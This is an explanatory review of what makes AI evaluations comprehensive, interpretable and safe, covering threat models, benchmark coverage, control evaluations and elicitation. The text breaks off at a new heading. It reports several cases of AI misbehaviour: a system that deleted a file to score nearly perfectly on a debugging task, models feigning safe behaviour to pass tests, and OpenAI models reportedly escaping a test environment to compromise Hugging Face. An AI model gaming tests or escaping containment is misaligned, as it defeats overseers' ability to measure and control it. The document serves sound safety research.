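# Desirable properties of AI evaluations: comprehensiveness, interpretability and safety

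## What an AI evaluation is and the three properties asked of it

An AI evaluation is a structured test that gathers evidence about what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers evaluate their own models before and after release. Government institutes and independent firms also run evaluations, which are valuable largely because these evaluators are independent of the developers. People who write about good evaluations often name three properties. A good evaluation is comprehensive, meaning it covers the risks that matter; interpretable, meaning people can read its result correctly; and safe, meaning it causes no unacceptable harm while it runs or afterwards. The grouping comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes.

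### The parts of an evaluation

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test of hacking skill. The evaluator gives a model computer code with a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals hidden text, and the model passes if it submits that text. The format comes from "capture the flag" contests, in which teams of human hackers race to find hidden text of this kind.

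Even this small test has all the usual parts: a task (find the flaw and use it), instructions, tools such as the ability to run code, an environment (the computer that holds the code) and a way of scoring. A model that works over many steps also needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did.

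Changing any of these parts changes what the test measures. If the flawed code was in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may write out the solution from memory, and the score then reflects recall instead of research skill. If the code was not in the training data but the model can search the web, it may find a write-up of the flaw. The test then measures how well the model uses known flaws and gives no evidence about whether it can find new ones. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but real attackers have the internet, so the test becomes less like the danger that prompted it.

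Scoring can go wrong in stranger ways. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which an AI system's score depended on whether its output matched the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The hidden-text test is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do when it tries. The same code could be used for a propensity evaluation, which measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. The evaluator would give the model an ordinary repair job without mentioning the hidden text, then check whether the model tries to get it anyway.

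Shevlane and colleagues call these "dangerous capability" and "alignment" evaluations. They want both because a person may misuse a capable model to cause extreme harm, or the model may use its abilities harmfully without anyone asking it to. By extreme harm they mean something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A developer who wants to release that model then needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended, which alignment evaluations help to provide.

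Propensity is the harder of the two to test. A language model's answer that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence about what it would do with a convincing opportunity to prevent the shutdown. An evaluator needs assurance across a huge range of situations, most of which nobody can stage or even foresee.

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, adds a third kind, control evaluations, which check whether safety measures still work when the model is trying to get around them.

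### The decisions that results feed

Evaluations are meant to inform decisions. For Shevlane and colleagues, the earliest decision is whether to train a model at all. Before a large training run, a developer can test smaller experimental models and models from earlier runs for warning signs. Worrying results may justify delaying the run, pausing it partway, changing the data or training method, or settling for a weaker model.

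The results then help developers decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use, such as training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Shevlane and his co-authors describe a gradual release, with more people getting access as evidence of safety builds up. Testing continues after release because users find new applications and developers update their models or connect them to new tools. Results also inform security, since a model with dangerous abilities needs protection against thieves, insiders, and possibly its own attempts to escape. Developers can also report results to regulators, other companies and the public.

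The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a procedure for part of this. It belongs to a voluntary 2025 code of practice that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable by criteria they wrote down beforehand. They must also leave a safety margin, in part because their tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

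### The 2023 list

Shevlane and colleagues named eleven desirable qualities for evaluations of extreme risk. Some describe a single test, and others describe a portfolio, which is the whole set of evaluations behind one decision. The paper specifies which for only three of them (threat models, fault-finding and difficulty). The other answers in the last column of the table below are inferred from the wording of each entry. A threat model describes a path from an AI system to a harm, including who or what acts, by what steps, and with which abilities.

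| Quality | What it asks for | Single test or portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| *Comprehensive* | | |
| Threat models | The tests together cover as many plausible paths to extreme harm as possible. | Portfolio |
| Automated and human-assisted | Cheap automatic tests run alongside tests in which people judge the model's output or interact with it. | Portfolio |
| Behavioural and mechanistic | Researchers study what the model does and, eventually, how its inner workings produce it. | Portfolio |
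| Fault-finding | Some testers go looking for cases where the model does something worrying. | Portfolio |
| Robust to deception | The test can rule out that a model is putting on safe behaviour in order to pass. | Single test |
| Surfacing latent capabilities | Testers bring out abilities that the model does not show by default, for example with better prompts or extra training. | Single test |
| Model lifecycle | Testing happens all through development, because the finished model may reveal little about the version before safety training. | Portfolio |
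| Model-level and system-level | Testers examine the model alone and also with the tools, filters and other models that surround it in use. | Portfolio |
| *Interpretable* | | |
| Legible | Some tests present risks in a way that people with little technical knowledge can follow. | Portfolio |
| Wide difficulty spectrum | Tasks range from easy to very hard, so that progress is visible before a model reaches a danger threshold. | Single test if possible, otherwise portfolio |
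| *Safe* | | |
| Safe to implement | Running the test in real-world settings brings no unacceptable risk. | Single test |

Comprehensiveness, as the list uses the term, is mostly a property of a developer's whole set of evaluations. A developer can have many excellent tests of hacking skill and still have a poor set overall if none of its tests cover biological weapons. Safety, by contrast, has to hold for each test, because one badly contained test can do damage however careful the others were.

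The list is also oddly proportioned, with eight qualities for comprehensiveness, two for interpretability and one for safety. The two-sentence safety entry states that testing dangerous abilities could involve real-world settings, with paid online workers as the example, and that this should not introduce unacceptable risk. It doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable, who decides, or how to keep a capable model inside its test. The same paper discusses the hazards of evaluation a few pages later, but as warnings rather than qualities to design for. This treatment of safety looks even thinner after the summer of 2026, when, according to reports mentioned in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

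### What the list left out

Readers from psychology or education, where testing has long been studied, will notice that the list hardly addresses whether the tests are good measurements. It omits construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is meant to measure. It also omits reliability, which is roughly whether the same test gives the same result twice and whether two raters agree.

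Ratings can be very unreliable even when experts make them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models on mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is complete agreement. The paper attributes this to a poor definition of what they were rating. It also treats reliability as a bare minimum, since raters can agree perfectly and still be measuring the wrong thing.

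The 2023 list mentions cost only in passing, in its entry on automated tests. Shevlane and colleagues knew about several of these problems. Their shutdown example is a validity problem, though they did not call it one, and they warned that a test loses its value once developers train models to pass it. They did not turn any of this into a requirement, probably because very few evaluations at the time were aimed at risks on this scale, so the pressing question was what to test for.

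Later lists addressed the gap. The EU code calls for high scientific and technical rigour, which the European Commission text divides into three parts. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free from methodological flaws. External validity means that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had already proposed these three in a list of four.

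The hidden-text test can lack any of these three properties. If the solution was in the training data, the test has no internal validity. If real attackers have the internet and the tested model does not, the test has less external validity. If a second team runs the same code under the same conditions and gets quite a different pass rate, the result is not reproducible.

Gekker and colleagues propose more practical criteria. They want a single test to have a realistic task, no presence in the training data, a stated difficulty, a clearly defined subject, and a scoring method that suits the decision. They also want "high signal density", which mostly means partial credit. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that gets 90% of the way and fails the last step scores zero, the same as a model that never got started. For a whole suite of tests, they want coverage, a deliberate choice of difficulty,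 a meaningful overall score, and overlap. The 2023 list includes breadth but not overlap. Several similar tests are safer to rely on than one because a strong model sometimes fails a test for an odd reason and a weak one sometimes gets lucky.

The burden of an evaluation became a formal criterion in 2026, when Mougan, Morlock and colleagues published *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They start from a principle of EU law under which regulators may not impose a heavy measure where a lighter one works equally well. They ask that an evaluation be realistic, sensitive to real changes in ability, specific to the risk in question, and rigorous. They then weigh the information such an evaluation provides against its burden, which includes money, computing time, staff and intrusion on the developer's business. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to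 measure the two on one scale.

The most official of the newer lists is the 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to decide first why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and then check that the test measures it. For running the test, it lists three aims: comparability between models, external validity and cost control. It builds on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST. NIST's announcement of that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices for validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

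The network's document is also much narrower than the 2023 list. It covers ready-made tests that a computer can score, mostly of capability. It excludes propensity evaluations, tests of safeguards, the special problems of testing AI agents, uplift studies (which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help), and even the interpretation of results. It therefore leaves out much of what Shevlane et al. meant by comprehensive.

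The later lists add little on safety. The EU code's three standards of rigour do not include it, although other parts of the code call for secure handling of models and for sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that isolate a model from other systems. The network's document mentions sandboxing briefly. Gekker and colleagues do not include safety among their ten properties, and they treat it as a drawback where it comes up. They cite tests that Phuong and colleagues ran without internet access, for safety reasons, as an example of testing that does not match many realistic attacks. Their point about realism is fair, but an evaluator who followed only their list would have good reason to restore internet access.

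### Why each property depends on the decision

An evaluation can be comprehensive only for a particular concern. Gekker and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary official who must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system. The official worries that software developers employed at power plants or waterworks could use the system to attack their own workplace. These developers can already program and know the site, so tests of basic coding or of scouting a target from outside add little. The more useful tests measure whether the system helps them move unnoticed from one computer to the next inside the network. The suggested danger threshold is that the system's code manages this, and does damage, 10% of the time. A portfolio of tests built around that question may serve this official very well, but for a colleague worried about foreign hackers, who have to get in from outside,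 it would miss the first half of the attack.

The depth of testing likewise depends on the decision. Mougan and colleagues compare three sets of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which code is faulty. If a model clearly fails with that much help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, and the evaluator can reasonably stop there. If it succeeds, the evaluator has learned little, because a real attack would require finding the flaw without that help. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws, but both cost more. HonestCyberEval is good enough for deciding whether to test further, but not for deciding that a model is dangerous.

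Some institutions already work in such steps. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a light tier of automated tests that takes a few days, a standard tier that takes one to two weeks, and an elevated tier, with extensive expert probing, that can take several weeks. Concerning or surprising results in one tier trigger the next. The EU code likewise lets companies run lighter tests during development that need not meet its three standards, but requires tests that meet all three before a model goes on the market. If a light test misses something, the heavier one never happens. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that how far a lower tier can stand in for a higher one is an open question.

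How interpretable an evaluation is depends on who is reading the results and what they need to decide. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four purposes. Engineers improving a model want quick tests with detailed diagnoses of errors, buyers choosing between models want a clear comparison, people deciding whether to release a model want to know about rare and serious failures, and scientists want a sound measure that others can reproduce. One score will rarely suit them all. In hacking tests, for example, a pass or fail on the whole task is suitable if the concern is an AI system that attacks on its own, but a score for each step is more useful if the concern is a human attacker who needs help with two or three hard steps.

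Even safety is relative, as the word "unacceptable" in the 2023 entry implies. A test with live internet access might be worth the risk when a release decision depends on the result, but it would be hard to justify for a routine check in the middle of training.

*From More to Better* (2026) points out that each evaluation added to serve another decision or reader widens coverage but makes the results as a whole harder to interpret. It proposes giving every evaluation a definite role. A test of one debugging skill may be there only to help engineers fix a weakness, while failing a test for a rare but damaging problem may be enough to block a launch even if the model has improved on average. Gekker and colleagues would also set the thresholds when designing the evaluation, so that experts debate what counts as dangerous before they see the model's scores.

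## Deciding which risks and settings to cover

An evaluator who wants broad coverage starts from the harms. They list threat models, break each one into steps, name the abilities each step needs, choose tests for those abilities, and mark the steps that no test covers. In much of the field, researchers instead built benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a set scoring method) for their own purposes, and other people later asked which risks the results bear on.

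### From a list of harms to a set of tests

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies that follow the EU's code of practice must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. They must also assess whether their own model's capabilities create other risks on the same scale.

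Catalogues of risks give some help with that wider search. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects many hundreds of risks from 74 frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares the repository to a map, useful for seeing which risks exist but not for measuring them.

A short list of risks can be fine if the developer explains what it leaves out. The AI developer Magic named four threat models: hacking, AI research and development, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and surviving without help), and possibly biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this list 50% for its coverage of known risks. It questioned why autonomous replication should stand in for loss of control as a whole, and found too little evidence that Magic had searched the wider literature.

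*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) derives tests of hacking ability from threat models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a person without technical expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The evaluator then picks proxy tasks, which a model can attempt safely and which track the dangerous ability. The danger threshold is based on human performance, and the system crosses it if it lifts the non-expert to the next tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

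Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to choose tasks that its model will fail, so they want outsiders to check the choice. They also suggest starting with the "easiest" threat models, which require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that a model acquires abilities in roughly the order that people do.

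### A coverage table for one risk

Evaluators can break an attack into the stages that security experts already use. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a standard seven-stage model in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven common types of attack. They then used records of real breaches and expert estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill. An AI system that makes a bottleneck easy changes the threat much more than one that speeds up a stage that was already easy.

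The attacker and target in the table below come from Goemans and colleagues. The stages, two of which are merged here, and most of the test types come from Rodriguez and colleagues. The gaps are inferred from the techniques Rodriguez and colleagues list for their tests and from the stages they describe as neglected.

| Stage | Abilities needed | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting the target | Gathering information and judging what matters | Simulated network to explore | Most test sets neglect this stage |
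| Preparing the attack | Writing malicious software | Programming tasks in a closed environment | None obvious |
| Delivering it | Getting in by technical means or by deceiving an employee | Technical challenges; experiments with people | The listed techniques are all technical, so deception goes untested |
| Exploiting a flaw | Finding and using weaknesses in software | Hidden-text challenges | None obvious; this stage gets the most attention |
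| Staying inside and in contact | Avoiding detection | Challenges with detection software running | Most test sets neglect this stage |
| Doing the damage | Stealing data or disrupting equipment | Simulated network with a final goal | The listed techniques all concern data, not equipment |
| The whole attack | Combining the steps and adapting when one fails | Long simulations; uplift studies with beginners | Scores on separate steps may not add up to this ability |

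Two of these gaps are serious for a power plant. Tricking an employee with a fake message is the first attack type on Rodriguez and colleagues' list, and disrupted equipment is the harm the plant's operators fear most. The last row applies to other risks too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a loss-of-control scenario would require a system to use several abilities together, in sequence and over long periods.

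Testing the neglected stages can change the conclusion about a model's risk. Rodriguez and colleagues ran 50 unpublished challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. It solved 11, with a success rate of about 6% on exploiting flaws but 40% on avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible. Testing only the exploitation stage would have shown very little cause for concern. Fifty challenges is a small sample to divide by stage, and the evasion tasks may have been easier for the model because they needed fewer long, exact commands. Still, this model's abilities were quite uneven, which is a reason to be careful with the easiest-first shortcut.

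### People, products and stages of development

The table leaves open who runs the test, on which version of the system, and when.

Automated tests are cheap to repeat, and they cover an attacker who builds an agent on top of the model and lets it work alone. They give little evidence about how much a beginner gains from chatting with the model. Uplift studies measure that gain directly, but they are expensive, and volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. Automated tests alone can therefore miss a model that is poor at hacking but very good at teaching it, while uplift studies alone can miss an agent that does more by itself than with a beginner directing it.

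Simulated users are so far a rough substitute for real people. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an experiment in which AI models and real people from four countries played the customers in retail tasks. An agent's success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones.

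Evaluators also choose between testing the bare model and testing the full product, with its tools, filters and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing both. Developers need to test the product to learn whether the safeguards work and what the tools add, and the bare model to learn what someone could do with it after stealing it or getting around the safeguards.

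How a product's AI agents are arranged can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally coordinated group of agents.

The Frontier Model Forum also advises testing both ordinary and hostile use. Ordinary requests can lead to unsafe behaviour too. Li and colleagues report that harmless requests did so in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake in OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that gives agents real tools in a closed environment.

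When to test a model depends on the threat. For misuse by customers, thorough tests just before release may be early enough, provided nobody steals the model first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing just before release is too late for a powerful model with aims of its own, which could do damage during training or while staff use it inside the company.

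Tests during training are supposed to give earlier warning by looking for precursor abilities, milder skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on this, because both kinds of ability might appear together, or the dangerous one might appear between two rounds of testing. If an evaluator stops testing at release, the results slowly go out of date.

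Testing every threat model in every setting would soon become impractical, so it makes sense to choose settings based on the threat model. For example, the risk of someone stealing the model calls for tests of the bare model, while the risk from a beginner using a public chatbot calls for tests of the product with a person using it.

### What existing benchmarks cover

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, 2022) was an early attempt at breadth. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites it for its emphasis on covering many scenarios. But a benchmark can cover many scenarios without testing any of the abilities that regulators worry about most.

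In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with whichever of the EU code's 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies the question tested. To check the labels, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

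On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or do AI research on its own. There were 31 questions on hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

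These percentages are easy to misread. They add up to more than 100% because a question can carry several labels. Each is an average in which TruthfulQA, with 790 questions, counts as much as MMLU, a general knowledge test with 115,700. Most of the "hallucination" questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, because the labelling counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes up not knowing something with making something up.

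Some of the labels look wrong. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts. The AI model labelled 1,852 of them as tests of the tendency to use abilities in harmful ways, and the same number as tests of hallucination. An academic exam seems unlikely to test the tendency to cause harm. Only 30 of the 597 hand-labelled questions came from this exam, so even bad errors there would have had little effect on the overall agreement.

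The bigger weakness is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mostly took ones that large developers report publicly, and none of the six is a dedicated test of dangerous abilities. Their survey of developers' reports shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these are not among the six. The zeros apply only to those six benchmarks, so *Measurement Without Validity* goes too far in applying them to the entire public benchmark corpus. The results still support Prandi and colleagues' more modest conclusion that a developer cannot cite popular benchmarks like these to show that it has assessed the EU's four risks.

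Newer counts give different results. Li and colleagues found 40 benchmarks for the safety of AI agents, six of them mainly about autonomy and control. Among the six, RepliBench has 86 tasks on self-replication, and AgentMisalignment includes tests of whether agents avoid oversight. Both date from 2025, the same year as Prandi and colleagues' study. None of the six covers autonomous AI research, but the survey leaves out pure tests of ability, where one would expect to find it.

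Having a benchmark for a risk is only a start. Of the 40, 34 run in simplified closed environments, and none focuses mainly on robustness. Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, but a good result in one row of a coverage table is therefore poor evidence about the other rows.

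Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues sorted 19 public benchmarks under the EU's four risks in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026). They first matched each benchmark to particular harms and then the harms to the risks, because the legal categories are too broad to test directly. All four risks now have some public tests, though Emmerson and colleagues describe the coverage as uneven and accept that other experts might sort the benchmarks differently.

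### Threats that nobody has listed

Every method so far depends on the list of threat models, and nobody can show that the list is complete. Barnett and Thiergart think more testing cannot remove this limit. People decide which abilities to test, but AI models learn from different material than people do, and in different ways. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that every expert has missed, so no one would have written a test for it.

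Deciding which risks to cover is easier in older safety fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a landmark 1975 US study of nuclear reactors split a disaster into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This method works when engineers can say in advance how the parts might fail. That is harder for general-purpose AI systems, because they work in open-ended settings and nobody can fully inspect how they reach their decisions.

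Goemans and colleagues have the same problem. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every attack by definition. They propose tests for the conventional attacks and are candid about leaving the novel ones to monitoring after release, so the tests don't cover every attack that the argument includes.

The objection is correct, but it is stronger for AI systems acting on their own than for misuse. For misuse, evaluators have to find only the threats that attackers would find. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially against amateurs, although they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short. For a system acting on its own, evaluators would have to anticipate any way the system might find to cause harm, which gets harder as systems improve. A good portfolio of evaluations can therefore support a limited claim, such as that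 a model gives beginners little help with known kinds of attack, but not the claim that the model is safe.

In the companion paper *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to argue that its threat models cover every relevant path to harm, that a model which fails the proxy tasks would also fail the real tasks they stand in for, and that testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Claims about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough. Outside experts would review the arguments, and development would have to stop if the experts found them inadequate.

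Barnett and Thiergart also believe that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified. Taken literally, then, their rule would stop work on the most advanced models now. Whether to accept that depends on who should carry the burden of proof, and test results will not settle that question. The declaration is useful even without the halt. A regulator can ask about a gap that a developer has written down, and writing it down has little downside unless the details would alert attackers to a new threat. Even so, Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks spell out which risks they do not cover.

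Evaluators can also look for risks that have not yet been identified. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors examine the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from familiar attack scenarios. For each, they ask what harm could follow if the system were good or bad at something. They trace paths forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm to the system. This may reveal hazards that familiar scenarios miss, although people still choose which categories to examine.

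Few benchmarks search in this open-ended way. Yu and colleagues judged that 170 of their 210 test only known risks with fixed triggers. Another 33 explore risks that researchers expect but do not yet understand well, for example by automatically altering prompts until one gets past a model's defences. Only two uncover risks that nobody had foreseen. Perez and colleagues created one of these by having language models write the tests, so AI-written tests can sometimes find new kinds of failure.

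More often they add variety to a threat already on the list. Emmerson and colleagues automatically altered the wording, tone and framing of benchmark questions, and placed the questions in invented work situations with documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish a task. When they counted only a model's worst response to each question, the scores of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points. Some drop is guaranteed, because the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average, but drops of this size suggest that testing a single wording can miss much worse responses.

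The rewriting sometimes changed what a question tested. A human rater compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. Questions about manipulation drifted most. *Measurement Without Validity* adds that a model writing tests may favour certain kinds of task or levels of difficulty, which is harder to see. A developer that relies on AI-written tests needs people to check both the individual questions and the mix of tasks and difficulty.

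Monitoring after release is the last resort for threats that all of this misses. Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer watches its own system and the wider world for new attacks, has a written procedure for revising its safety argument, and can take the system offline quickly. They say this could fail because harm may come faster than the response, or because a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product that earns money. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot withdraw the model at all, because other people have copies. Monitoring after release also starts too late for the model that Barnett and Thiergart worry about most, one that does its damage while still inside the company.

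## Drawing out abilities the model does not show by default

Even a test aimed at the right threat can miss an ability the model has. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the tester gave it a confusing prompt, a broken tool or too little time. Elicitation means fixing these testing problems so that the model shows its full ability.

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of one common type of software flaw in a test called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart use this case to argue that capability tests give lower bounds on what a model can do. A model that completes a task without having memorised the answer can do at least that much, but if it fails, another team may still get it to succeed a month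 later.

A model can have much stronger abilities than it shows by default. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest thing to try, and it mostly exposes misunderstandings. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists many of these in its guidelines for evaluators, including models that do not know today's date or how their tools work, leave part of the job for a human to finish, or wait for approval that nobody will give. A sentence or two in the prompt can often fix these problems.

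A prompt can also fit a handful of tasks too closely. For example, telling a model to check every step may help on short tasks but make it run out of budget on long ones. Using one prompt for every model can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is.

Tools and scaffolds show what a model can do when it can run code, see the result and try again. They take engineering time, and more elaborate ones do not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the organisation's plain scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. GPT-5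 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best.

The researcher resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have done worse than Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

This is much smaller than the improvement in the Naptime case. One likely reason is that METR's simple scaffolds already supplied the basics, and newer models need less help to work as agents. The products are also designed for a user who checks in, and GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering further help when there was no user. A sophisticated scaffold can therefore make a model appear less capable than it is. A bug can have the same effect. METR's scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces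 or line breaks.

### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (small chunks of text) a model may read and write during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the limit rises and the model may answer more than once. The study tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times. In half of these runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct; in the rest, it was told only that the answer had been saved.

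| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from answering again (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
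| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains are averages across the six models. The last two columns overlap because extra answers use tokens, so they should not be added together. The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve tasks and vary greatly between models.

Repeated attempts show whether a model can reach a right answer at all. McFadyen and colleagues, like most people who run such tests, counted a task as solved if any answer was right, which can mislead. This is fair for hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked, but less so for medical advice, where the user may not know which of five answers to trust. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most of the benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench,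 where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering again added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

An evaluator can also use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average by less than three points, and three of the newer models did worse.

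Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks, because a fixed limit cuts those off first. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, used a stricter time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend over the past year that was about 60% steeper.

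A single run is often inexpensive, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and at most $60. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each equal gain required adding twice as many tokens as the one before.

Some tasks need much larger budgets than many coding benchmarks allow. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks models to rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. One run took 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10, which would have stopped the $251 run long before the end. The original programs are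 public, so the models may have seen them in training, although Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorization does not explain most of the results.

A larger token budget does not always improve results. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens, while the table shows almost no gain on the same kind of test because its comparison starts from budgets that were already large.

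A flat result can also be misleading. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. The models had plenty of tokens left and might have used them better with a scaffold that pushed them towards a different approach.

### Versions with fewer safeguards

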